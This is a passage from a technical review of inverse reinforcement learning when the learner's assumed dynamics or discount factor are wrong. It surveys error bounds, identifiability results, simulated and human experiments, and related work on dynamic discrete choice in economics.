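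To obtain a single reward, van der Laan and colleagues impose a normalisation, such as setting the reward for one reference action in each state to zero, as economists often do for an outside option. This determines the learner's state values, so only one compatible reward of the form $R(s,a)$ remains. If the demonstrator takes the reference action at least 10 per cent of the time in every state, no state value can exceed $2.3/(1-\gamma)$, so a small error in $\tau_A$ can cause only a limited error in the reward. They estimate the transition function and the policy from the same trajectories. If these estimates improve fast enough, the errors in their estimates of policy values shrink with the square root of the number of trajectories. They treat $\gamma$ as known, because observed choices identify it only with further assumptions or data.

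### Viano and colleagues' bound on performance

Viano, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, published in 2021, bound the loss of performance instead of the error in the reward. Their expert acts optimally in an environment with transition function $\tau_T$. The learner works in another environment, so $\tau_A=\tau_E$, and observes only how often the expert visits each state. Among the policies that visit the states equally often in its own environment, it chooses the one with the highest causal entropy. The true reward depends only on the state and never exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size. Compared with a learner whose expert acted in the learner's own environment, this one loses at most

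$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta.$$

When rewards depend only on states, a policy's return depends only on how often it visits each state. A learner that matches the expert's visit frequencies therefore earns as much in its own environment as the expert earned in the other one. The loss is the difference between the best possible returns in the two environments, which does not depend on the inferred reward.

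Viano and colleagues call the bound tight and give an example. An agent chooses between an action that leads to a good state, worth 1 per step, and one that leads to a bad state, worth −1 per step. It then stays forever in whichever state it reaches. The better action fails 5 per cent of the time in the expert's environment but never in the learner's. To match how often the expert visits each state, the learner takes the worse action 5 per cent of the time. With $\gamma=0.9$ it earns 8.1 instead of 9, a loss of 0.9. Here $\delta=0.1$, so the bound is 9.

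The loss in this example is $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is proportional to the mismatch, like the bound, but smaller than the bound by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The example shows that the loss can grow linearly with the mismatch, but not that the bound's constant is the best possible.

The learner must also be able to match the expert's state visits. If the better action always works for the expert but fails 5 per cent of the time for the learner, the learner cannot avoid the bad state entirely, so the bound does not apply. Viano and colleagues show that a match exists exactly when a matrix built from the learner's transition probabilities and the expert's visits satisfies a rank condition.

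One use they suggest is deciding how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment needs to be. To guarantee a loss below 1 per cent of the largest possible return, $\delta$ must be below 0.0011 with $\gamma=0.9$, and below about 0.0001 with $\gamma=0.99$.

A learner can meet this performance bound and still be wrong about the expert's goals. Viano and colleagues note that one could infer a reward using any of several candidate environments, and each reward would reproduce the expert's state visits in the environment used to infer it. A learner that doesn't know the expert's environment cannot tell which reward to trust, so they propose a robust version of MCE IRL.

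### A bound that assumes one best reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, do bound the error in the reward itself. They describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the value of a goal, and the learner chooses the parameters that make the demonstrations most likely. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Their main result is that

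$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the demonstrator's real action probabilities differ from the ones the learner's model predicts for the true reward. The average runs over the states the demonstrator visits.

They then bound $D$ for an error in the dynamics and for an error in the discount factor. Substituting these bounds gives

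$$\frac{4|A|R_{\max}}{c\,(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4|A|R_{\max}}{c\,(1-\gamma_A)(1-\gamma_T)}\,|\gamma_A-\gamma_T|$$

as limits on the expected squared error. Since the error is squared, halving the bound on the distance itself requires a quarter of the error in the model.

The constant $c$ comes from the assumption that the policies are strongly log-concave in the parameters. For each action in each state, write $\ell(\theta)$ for the logarithm of its probability under the parameters $\theta$. Any two parameter lists must then satisfy

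$$\ell(\theta)+\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)-\ell(\theta')\;\ge\;\frac c2\,\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

The logarithm of each action's probability must therefore curve downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits best, and they treat ambiguity as a separate problem from misspecification.

Skalse and Abate's results on ambiguity give strong reason to doubt this assumption. An invisible component does not change the policy, so the logarithm of the policy is flat in its direction and cannot curve by a fixed amount. The assumption fails whenever the parameters can express such a component. In the three-state example, the learner's model depends only on $a+0.91b$, so adding 0.91 to $a$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ has no effect on it. If the learner already knows that the first step gives no reward, only $b$ is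 unknown, and the learner infers 1.98 instead of 2. The bound describes this second learner well. Taken literally, the inequality also fails in any state where the unknown parameters do not affect the choice, such as the courier's village with its two equivalent lanes.

Hong and colleagues argue that log-concavity is a natural property. For example, making chocolate better will not lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, and warn that relying on the bound where the assumption fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference.

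Hong and colleagues also prove a negative result. For any finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator who differs very slightly from the learner's model but leads the learner to infer a reward far from the true one. This demonstrator is unusually likely to choose the actions in the data, but only within ranges so narrow that the overall probabilities barely change. They consider this unlikely in practice, which seems fair. But the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe arises with ordinary noisy demonstrators and unlimited data, so this argument does not rule it out.

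### Restricting what the reward can depend on

An analyst has to restrict the rewards the learner may return as well as the true reward, because even when the true reward is ordinary, misleading rewards also fit the observed behavior. In an appendix to *Partial Identifiability*, Skalse and Abate show that their proofs fail for some restricted classes of rewards.

Rewards of the form $R(s,a)$ are the most common example. They don't depend on where the action leads, so no two of them differ by S'-redistribution alone, and the theorem about a wrong transition function no longer applies directly. In the slippery grid, the learner could not return reward B, which depends on where the agent lands.

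However, Skalse and Abate note at the end of the same discussion that shaping combined with redistribution survives the restriction. The learner can add $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_A[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$ for any $\Phi$, because averaging over next states removes the dependence on $s'$. In the real world this splits into

$$\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_T[\Phi]-\Phi(s)\big)+\gamma(\mathbb{E}_A-\mathbb{E}_T)[\Phi].$$

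The first part is harmless, but the second grows without limit as $\Phi$ grows. If the transition function is wrong for only one action in one state, the second part is a bonus of arbitrary size for taking that action, as it was without the restriction.

Suppose again that the learner thinks the ferry gets through four times in ten, when the real figure is eight. These three rewards all explain why the courier takes it 82 per cent of the time:

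| Road | Ferry | Either lane from the village | Ferry's real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 10 | −3.3 |
| 9 | 9.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 18 | 14.7 | −10 | 3.9 |

The rewards in the first row are correct for the road and the village, but they still reverse her preference. The learner's model overestimates how often the ferry lands at the village, where a landing leads to a payment of 10. To compensate, the learner lowers the ferry's own reward to 3.9, although its true average is 7.5. A learner that adjusted only the fare got the preference right, because it was given the fact that the customer pays on delivery. An $R(s,a)$ reward merges the payment with the assumed probability of delivery. In the second row, the village is worth nothing, so an error about how often the ferry lands there does no harm.

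Restricting rewards to $R(s,a)$ does not help when the discount factor is wrong either. In the three-state example, each action has only one possible outcome, so all the misleading rewards already have this form.

Model errors can cause much smaller reward errors when the reward depends only on the current state, $R(s)$. Viano and colleagues use such rewards, reasoning that the right action for a goal varies with the dynamics, so a learner should not carry over rewards for actions. For a noisy demonstrator, two such rewards predict the same policy only if they differ by shaping with a $\Phi$ whose average next value is the same for every action in a given state. A constant $\Phi$ always meets this condition, but it only adds a constant to the reward. If no other $\Phi$ meets it, the inferred reward is unique up to a constant. This requires the agent's choices, taken together, to distinguish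 all the states from one another.

When that condition holds and only the discount factor is wrong, the learner infers

$$R_H(s)=R^*(s)+\frac{\gamma_T-\gamma_A}{\gamma_A}\,V^*(s)+\text{constant}.$$

With $\gamma_T=0.90$ and $\gamma_A=0.91$, the error is 1.1 per cent of $V^*$, or at most 11 per cent of the largest reward. With $\gamma_T=0.99$ and $\gamma_A=0.98$, it can be as large as the largest reward, because a patient agent's state values are much larger. So even here, the error in $\gamma$ has to be small compared with $1-\gamma$ to keep the reward error small.

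If $\tau_A$ is wrong, a reward of the form $R(s)$ usually cannot reproduce the policy exactly, because there are more action frequencies to match than states to assign rewards to. The learner returns the best-fitting reward, which approaches the true reward as $\tau_A$ approaches $\tau_T$.

The condition fails wherever the agent passes through states in which it has no choice of action. Suppose one option at a junction is a corridor of two rooms. Adding $0.91k$ to the reward in the first room and subtracting $k$ from the reward in the second leaves the corridor's value unchanged for a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91, whatever $k$ is. At the agent's real discount factor of 0.90, the same change alters the corridor's value by $0.01k$.

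Skalse and Abate give another class that can help when the discount factor is wrong, namely rewards that are nonzero on only one transition. No two of these rewards differ by potential shaping. They also caution that, for any restricted class, if the inferred reward must rank policies in exactly the true order, a Boltzmann-rational learner tolerates a wrong $\tau$ only if, for every reward in the class, the error changes the predicted policy only in a way that a different $\beta$ could. Few classes of interest are likely to have this property.

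### Priors and a preference for small rewards

Skalse and Abate sketch how their framework could treat large rewards as improbable instead of excluding them. Suppose the true reward lies in some set of likely rewards, such as simple or sparse ones, with probability 95 per cent. If the learner returns a member of that set whenever one is compatible with the observed behaviour, and its model is $\epsilon$-robust within the set, then the inferred reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward with probability at least 95 per cent. They leave specific results to future work.

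In the three-state example, suppose $a$ and $b$ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the learner assumes $\gamma_A=0.91$. After the learner sees the demonstrations, its distribution for $b$ has mean 0.9 and standard deviation $0.74\sigma$. The preference reverses if $b$ exceeds 80.

- With $\sigma=10$, that is more than ten standard deviations away.
- With $\sigma=100$, the probability is 14 per cent.
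- With $\sigma=100$ and an assumed discount factor of 0.901, $b$ would have to exceed 800, again more than ten standard deviations away.

The prior does the work here, since the demonstrations provide no evidence about $b$ beyond its relation to $a$.

Another approach is to return the smallest compatible reward, as many algorithms roughly do when they penalise large parameters. In the gamble from the section on transition functions, the smallest compatible pair by sum of squares is 1 and 1, which happens to be the true pair. In the three-state example, it is 0.98 and 0.90. These rewards make the detour worth 1.79 at the real discount factor, so it is still preferred, although the individual rewards are far from the true values of 0 and 2. The difference would matter to a planner with a discount factor of 0.40, because the true rewards make the detour worth 0.8, less than the direct route,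 and the inferred ones make it worth 1.34.

Some compatible reward is guaranteed to be close to the true one, so if the true reward is at most $M$ in absolute value, some compatible reward is at most $M\big(1+\delta/(1-\gamma)\big)$ in absolute value. A learner that picks the compatible reward with the smallest maximum absolute value therefore stays within that limit without knowing $M$, and the linear bound on its loss follows.

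Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion about such preferences, which they call inductive bias. They prove that if the inferred reward must belong to the same class as the true one, robustness does not depend on which compatible reward the learner picks. When the error is instead measured by a distance between rewards, they argue that the choice cannot matter much. But both arguments require the learner to succeed on demonstrations produced under its own $\tau_A$ as well as on the real ones, which are produced under a different $\tau_E$. The learner never receives the first kind from its demonstrator. If it only has to succeed on the real demonstrations, the choice can matter a great deal, as the log-policy reward illustrates.

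Such a preference does not help when the demonstrator has a wrong model of the environment. The two couriers who wrongly believe that the ferry gets through only four times in ten behave identically, and both of their reward functions fall within a cap of 10. Their beliefs are off by 40 percentage points, an error large enough that their real preferences can be opposite even when no reward is large.

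## What experiments with wrong dynamics and discounting have found

The theorems of Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, and the bounds in the last section limit their size. Experiments show what happens with the particular rewards researchers have tried. To measure the error in an inferred reward, an experimenter has to know the true one, which is hard with people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that anyone trying to establish volunteers' real rewards would have to infer them from behaviour or self-reports, and could make the same kind of error as the learner.

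Most researchers therefore simulate the demonstrator. They choose a reward, compute how an agent with a false belief or a given degree of impatience would pursue it, and give the resulting behaviour to a learner that assumes a different belief or degree of impatience. In the first three sets of experiments below, the researchers also judge the result under the learner's transition function, so $\tau_A=\tau_E$ and only the demonstrator's $\tau_T$ differs.

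### Demonstrators who misjudge the dynamics

Hong and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2022 on three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares. The reward for reaching the goal is $\theta$, whose true value is 3. Lava squares trap the agent and give no reward, while a waypoint square traps it but gives a reward of 1. The agent slips, moving in an unintended direction, 30 per cent of the time. The learner is given this slip rate and assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.98, so it only has to infer $\theta$. The simulated demonstrator underestimates how often it slips, so it heads past the lava to the goal when a better-informed agent might choose the waypoint.

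The researchers computed exactly how often the demonstrator visits each state, so these results contain no sampling error. They varied how wrong she was about slips and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her policy and the one the learner expected, along with the squared error in $\theta$. The squared error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. In one gridworld, both rose faster with the slip error than in the other two. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the reward error than how wrong her beliefs were.

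The design may partly explain this gentle shape. The learner chose $\theta$ from 64 values between 1 and 4. A demonstrator who ignores slips should make the goal look more valuable than it is, but the learner cannot infer a value above 4, so the squared error from overestimation cannot exceed 1. With only one unknown number, the reward also cannot have an invisible component.

The same researchers obtained similar results with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position on a scale from 0 to 1. The demonstrator overestimated how much sideways acceleration a unit of engine power produces, so she used too little power and came down short of the pad. The researchers repeated each test ten times, using 10,000 observations each time.

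Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner was then given a series of models of the player, ranging from a near-optimal policy to the human one. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the model approached the human policy, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible reward. This is the only evidence from real people in these experiments, but it does not isolate false beliefs about dynamics, because each model in the series is a mixture of two fixed policies rather than a model that has gravity slightly wrong.

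### Short-sighted demonstrators

Hong and colleagues repeated the gridworld tests with demonstrators whose discount factor was lower than the 0.98 the learner assumed. An impatient demonstrator prefers the nearby waypoint, so the learner undervalues the goal. The squared error again grew less than proportionally to the divergence between the policies.

A rough calculation shows why the error is gradual here. Suppose the goal is five steps further away than the waypoint, and ignore slips. The demonstrator compares $\theta\gamma_T^5$ with 1. A learner that reproduces this ratio with its own discount factor infers

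$$3\times\left(\frac{\gamma_T}{0.98}\right)^5,$$

which is 2.85 for a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.97 and 1.96 for one with 0.90. An error of 0.01 therefore changes the reward by 0.15. In the three-state example, an error of the same size could reverse a preference, but that learner had two unknown rewards to set against each other.

Chan and colleagues found much greater harm in 2021. They generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions each, and gave the learner 64 candidate rewards, which assigned one of four values to leaving each of three states. Their simulated demonstrators had several kinds of bias:

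- Some misjudged how much control they had. They raised each transition probability to a power $n$ and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With $n=2$, a ferry that gets through 80 per cent of the time seems to get through 94 per cent of the time.
- Some were optimists or pessimists, who overestimated the probability of outcomes they would like or dislike.
- Some were short-sighted, with a low discount factor, a plan that stopped after $h$ steps, or hyperbolic discounting.

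The learner observed journeys of 3, 15 or 30 actions and computed the probability of each candidate reward by Bayes' rule. It was scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score $\ln 64\approx4.16$.

A learner that assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour with $\beta=10$ did far worse than one with the right model of the demonstrator's bias, and in some cases worse than one that ignored the demonstrations. In one example, a 5 by 5 grid has a reward at the top and another at the bottom. A demonstrator who plans only a few steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and walks towards it. The learner assumes that she considered both rewards, so it infers that the bottom one cannot be much smaller than the top one.

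Small errors per step can add up to a result this bad. If each observed action makes some wrong candidate reward look 1.2 times as likely as the true one, then after 30 actions the wrong candidate looks about 240 times as likely, and the log loss is at least 5.5. More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. However, these results do not show how far the inferred rewards were from the truth, because log loss is equally bad whether the learner is certain of a reward almost identical to the true one or of the opposite reward.

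The comparison also changes two things at once, because the paper defines the short-sighted demonstrators as always taking the action that looks best to them, while the learner assumes both full foresight and random mistakes. A cleaner test had the learner assume the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, such as a low discount factor slightly different from the demonstrator's. In many cases this learner did much better than the one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Learners that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor for a demonstrator who planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse, also did better than the Boltzmann learner.

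With 30 actions, a learner that modelled the bias exactly could infer the reward better from a biased demonstrator than from a perfectly rational one. This was true at some strength of every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses. The most informative demonstrators were strong optimists, followed by those with $n=0.1$, who would think that the ferry gets through only 53 per cent of the time.

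Chan and colleagues saw the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car merges between two slower ones and the driver's preference for speed has one of four strengths. Guessing uniformly among the four gives a log loss of 1.386. When the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned, its log loss was 0.690 for drivers who planned 3 steps ahead, 0.824 for 5 steps and 1.383 for 7 steps. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead behaved similarly however much they cared about speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing from watching them. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

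### Experts who act in another environment

In their 2021 experiments, Viano and colleagues put the expert and the learner in different versions of the same environment. They used four gridworlds and a fifth grid called ObjectWorld, in which the reward depends on how close the agent is to coloured objects. In each environment, a random jump to any square replaced the intended move with a probability that ranged from 0 to 0.2 for the expert and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner, in steps of 0.05. When these probabilities differed most, the $\ell^1$ distance $\delta$ between the two transition functions was just under 0.4.

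Viano and colleagues measured the standard MCE learner's return in its own environment, under the true reward. The return fell as the gap between the environments grew. They describe the decline as linear, and it was far smaller than their bound allows. In one gridworld, where the worst squares have a reward of −100, the plotted returns lie roughly between −150 and −300. For rewards of that size and $\delta=0.4$, the bound allows a loss of up to 3,600 even with a discount factor of only 0.9.

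One remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. This improved performance when the mismatch in dynamics was large, but sometimes reduced it slightly when the mismatch was small.

They also tested a grid with continuous states and actions, using the same range of mismatches and five random seeds. The version trained against an opponent did better than the baseline, which was a different algorithm, relative entropy IRL, but the comparison does not show whether the baseline's decline was also linear.

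These experiments measure only the learner's performance. The learner infers its reward and plans in the same environment, so a reward with many large offsetting entries would have produced the same return.

### Performance and reward error

A high return is weak evidence that an inferred reward is right, even when the learner's model is correct. Besides computing log loss, Chan and colleagues ran a second IRL algorithm on the driving task and compared the inferred weights with the true ones. They then measured the return from optimising the inferred reward, on a scale where 1 is the best possible return and 0 is the return from driving straight ahead at constant speed.

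| Steps the driver plans ahead | Cosine similarity to the true weights | Angle | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 3° | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 20° | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 70° | 0.856 |

The most accurate reward weights did not produce the highest return, and weights 70 degrees from the true ones still earned 86 per cent of the best possible return. The researchers started the algorithm at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck in a poor solution. This is impossible in a real application, where the true weights are unknown, so the algorithm would probably perform worse there.

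Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer a reward from up to four kinds of simulated feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, ratings, and signals to stop. They report the return, scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about optimal, and, in three gridworlds, the EPIC distance to the true reward. In a gridworld with a cliff, ratings alone led to a return of 41.1 and stop signals alone to 84.1, yet both inferred rewards were at an EPIC distance of 0.593 from the true one. With all four kinds of feedback, the return was 100.0, but the distance was still 0.481. EPIC ignores the dynamics, so part of that distance may be harmless, but no one could tell from the return alone that the distance was above zero.

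Baur and colleagues changed the environment, and therefore $\tau_E$, after the learner had inferred its reward, rather than giving the learner a wrong $\tau_A$ or $\gamma_A$. They then trained new policies on the fixed reward. They made the gridworlds more random, altered the proportions of a simulated double pendulum, and increased the gravity and wind in Lunar Lander. Returns fell as the changes grew. In the gridworlds, rewards inferred from all four kinds of feedback were more robust than rewards from a single kind, and more robust than a policy that imitated the demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, rewards inferred from demonstrations alone were also much more robust than imitation. This is some evidence that inferred rewards of ordinary size transfer to moderately different dynamics, although the measure is again performance.

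They did test one wrong assumption about the demonstrator, by making the demonstrations noisier than the learner believed. With demonstrations alone, the return fell from 80.4 to 15.0 in the cliff gridworld and from 95.0 to 9.9 in the gridworld with sparse rewards. With all four kinds of feedback, it fell from 100 to 38.1 in the first and 50.0 in the second. A wrong value of $\beta$ is harmless when data is unlimited, but here the learner saw only one demonstration. Noisier demonstrations also contain less information, so these results do not separate the effect of the false assumption from that of the poorer data.

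With scarce data, the two sources of error are hard to tell apart. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) separates them in theory for a learner that infers rewards from comparisons. One part of its error bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, while another depends on the accuracy of the learned dynamics model. Reducing one error can increase the other, as in the shortened-horizon experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025), who also let the learner choose its discount factor by cross-validation.

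### Why large invisible components did not appear

None of these experiments found a tiny error in the dynamics or the discount factor that reversed the inferred preferences, but the table shows that most of them gave little opportunity for this to happen.

| Experiment | What differed | Rewards the learner could return | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, gridworlds | $\tau_T$ or $\gamma_T$ | 64 values of one number | Error in that number |
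| Hong and colleagues, Lunar Lander | $\tau_T$ | 32 values of one number | Error in that number |
| Chan and colleagues, random MDPs | $\tau_T$ or discounting | 64 combinations of three numbers | Log loss |
| Viano and colleagues, grids | $\tau_T$ | Functions of the state | Return |
| Baur and colleagues | $\tau_E$ | A neural network over states and actions | Return and EPIC distance |

In the first three rows, the researchers fixed a short list of bounded rewards in advance, so the learner could not return entries in the hundreds that cancel each other out. Viano and colleagues gave the learner more freedom, but their measure cannot detect invisible components. Baur and colleagues gave it the most freedom, but they penalized departures from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each reward, so the penalty for a value such as 80 is extremely large.

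The learner's search method can also keep these components out of the inferred reward. Many IRL algorithms start from an initial reward and repeatedly adjust it to make the demonstrations more likely. An invisible component doesn't affect how likely the demonstrations are, so if the reward is a table of numbers, plain gradient descent leaves that component as it was at the start.

In the three-state example, the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and must find $a$ and $b$ such that $a+0.91b=1.8$. Each step of gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 1 to 0.91. The table shows where gradient descent ends from four starting points, and the detour's resulting value at the agent's real discount factor of 0.90, compared with 1 for the direct route.

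| Starting $a$, $b$ | Final $a$, $b$ | Detour at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.98, 0.90 | 1.79 |
| −1, 1 | 0.03, 1.94 | 1.78 |
| −50, 50 | −46.55, 53.14 | 1.27 |
| −100, 100 | −94.09, 105.38 | 0.75 |

All four final rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly, but only the last reverses the agent's preference. Programmers would rarely see a reversal because they commonly start the reward at zero or at small random numbers. Starting at zero leads to the smallest reward that fits the demonstrations, even without an explicit penalty on its size.

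The argument is exact only for plain gradient descent on a table of rewards or a weighted sum of features. Viano and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each number separately, so it can introduce an invisible component. In a neural network, one change to the weights alters many rewards at once, which may have the same effect. None of these researchers report testing how the inferred reward depends on the starting point, so how far a network drifts in practice is still unknown.

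Starting from zero doesn't help when the demonstrator's model is the one that differs. The danger then comes from large offsetting rewards in the true reward, which the experimenter chooses. Hong and colleagues set the goal reward to 3, and Chan and colleagues gave their demonstrators three rewards from a short list. Neither group gave a simulated demonstrator large offsetting rewards like the 90 and −98 of the earlier example. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, errors grew gradually for demonstrators with simple goals. An experiment could add larger and larger offsetting rewards to the true reward to find where the growth stops being gradual. It could not establish how often people's real preferences contain such rewards, because the experimenter chooses the rewards in a simulation.

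## Whether demonstrations can reveal a wrong model

For the two noisy models of the demonstrator, some reward always reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, whatever transition function and discount factor the learner assumes. So even if the inferred reward reproduces the demonstrations closely, that doesn't show that the learner's model of the environment is right.

### A perfect fit under any model

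For an MCE demonstrator, the logarithm of the policy is such a reward. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who gives every action some probability, the counterpart is

$$A(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

A reward that is zero for the most frequent action in each state and negative for the others gives every state a value of 0, whatever the assumed dynamics $\tau_A$ and discount factor $\gamma_A$ are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states the general result that the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

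The learner therefore cannot use the likelihood of the demonstrations to rank assumed models. In the three-state example, the agent chooses a detour over a direct route worth 1 69 per cent of the time. Suppose the learner knows that the first step of the detour gives no reward and has to infer the reward for the second.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred reward for the second step | Predicted share of detours |
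|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.60 | 69% |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 1.82 | 69% |

All three rows predict the same behaviour, so we cannot distinguish them by collecting more demonstrations in the same environment or by testing their predictions on held-out demonstrations.

If we assume the reward depends only on the current state, a wrong model usually won't fit the demonstrations exactly. But the misfit doesn't show which assumption failed. The transition function may be wrong, or the person may care about how she gets somewhere as well as where she ends up.

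### Correcting the model afterwards

An engineer who only wants to copy a skill may never notice that the learner's model is wrong. The error can appear when someone improves the model but keeps the reward inferred with the old one.

In the three-state example, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 may infer rewards of −91.02 and 102 for the two steps of the detour, and its planner then takes the detour, as the agent does. If the engineer later learns that the agent's discount factor is 0.90 and updates only the planner's discount factor, the planner switches to the direct route, which is worse by 0.8 under the agent's own rewards. The correction makes the planner worse because the errors in the inferred rewards had been cancelling the error in the discount factor.

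She can avoid this by rerunning the inference with the corrected value. Every reward that fits must then satisfy $a+0.90b=1.8$, which makes the detour worth 1.8 at 0.90. So anyone who receives an inferred reward also needs the model that produced it to use the reward safely.

The inferred reward can also mislead anyone who reads it as a description of a person's preferences. They might conclude from the value of −91.02 that the agent strongly dislikes the first step, when the agent doesn't mind it.

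### The same problem in economics

Economists call their version of the problem dynamic discrete choice. Their usual model gives the same choice probabilities as the MCE model but explains the randomness differently. In their model, each person always picks the option that is best for her, and her choices look random because part of her reward is visible only to her.

Without further restrictions, an analyst cannot infer the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what her actions lead to from her choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust credit this result to several papers, including a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In a world with three states and two actions, like the courier's, the analyst learns only three numbers from choices. By Rawat and Rust's count, the discount factor, rewards and beliefs contain 22, even after the analyst has fixed the reward of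 one action in every state.

Economists usually fill the gap with assumptions. They often take the discount factor as given, and they commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which the analyst can then estimate from records of what happened. Assuming rational expectations sets $\tau_T$ equal to the physical dynamics, so it rules out false beliefs.

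Sometimes the analyst knows the reward and can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, which assumes that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

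### A restriction that identifies the discount factor

According to Rawat and Rust, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor if people have rational expectations. One useful restriction is that two choices have the same immediate reward but lead to different futures.

Suppose an agent can face either of two junctions. At each one, she can stop for a reward of 1 or go on for an unknown reward $a$, which is the same at both. Going on leads from the first junction to a red room and from the second to a blue one. In each room she can leave for nothing or do a job for an unknown reward, and then the process ends. With $\beta=1$, her choices determine everything:

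- In the red room she does the job 88 per cent of the time, so it is worth 2 to her.
- In the blue room she does it 73 per cent of the time, so it is worth 1.
- At the first junction she goes on 69 per cent of the time, so $a+2\gamma-1=0.8$.
- At the second she goes on 48 per cent of the time, so $a+\gamma-1=-0.1$.

Subtracting the last equation from the one before it gives $\gamma=0.9$, and then $a=0$. The two junctions differ only in what comes later, so the difference in her choices measures how much she cares about later rewards.

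If $a$ could differ between the junctions, any discount factor would fit again. If going on actually gives 0.05 more reward from the second junction than from the first, the analyst would infer a discount factor of 0.85. If the two rooms differed in value by only 0.1 instead of 1, the same 0.05 would shift the estimate by 0.5. The restriction therefore gives a good estimate only when the two futures differ a lot in value and the immediate rewards hardly differ between the junctions.

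The example also assumes that the rewards for stopping and for leaving a room are known. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is far from harmless. If it is wrong, the model still fits the choices perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong and predictions for new circumstances may be too.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Some researchers have tried to infer the demonstrator's beliefs along with her reward, instead of assuming that her model is accurate. This is difficult in the courier example because her choices don't determine both. If she believes that the ferry gets through with probability $p$ and the fare is $c$, then the ferry is worth $p-c$ more to her than the road. Her choices reveal only this difference. A difference of 0.3 could mean a belief of 0.8 and a fare of 0.5, or a belief of 0.4 and a fare of 0.1.

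Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat three things as unknown: the agent's reward, its beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics. They assume an MCE agent and search for the parameters that maximise

$$\sum\Big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\log P_{\theta_T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The second term depends only on the real dynamics. The agent's beliefs and the reward both enter only through the policy in the first term, so the data constrain them only jointly. The form of the model can separate them. Herman and colleagues describe the reward with a weighted sum of chosen features and the beliefs with a limited set of parameters, and one parameter can affect many choices.

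If the courier sometimes carries a parcel that pays 20 instead of 10, the ferry's advantage for that parcel is $2p-c$. If $p$ and $c$ are the same for both kinds of parcel, advantages of 0.3 with the ordinary parcel and 1.1 with the valuable one imply a belief of 0.8 and a fare of 0.5. But if she is more pessimistic when the parcel is valuable, and her belief drops to 0.7, her advantage with that parcel is 0.9. The learner then infers a belief of 0.6 and a fare of 0.3, which are both wrong even though they fit both sets of choices perfectly.

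Herman and colleagues report more accurate rewards and transition models on a synthetic MDP and a transfer task. Experts rarely visit bad states, so their demonstrations contain few transitions from those states. Part of the gain comes from treating the experts' avoidance of certain actions as some evidence about where those actions lead.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch a person perform tasks whose rewards they know, and find the beliefs that best explain her actions. They then use these beliefs to infer her reward in a new task. In the courier example, a known fare of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.3 imply a belief of 0.8.

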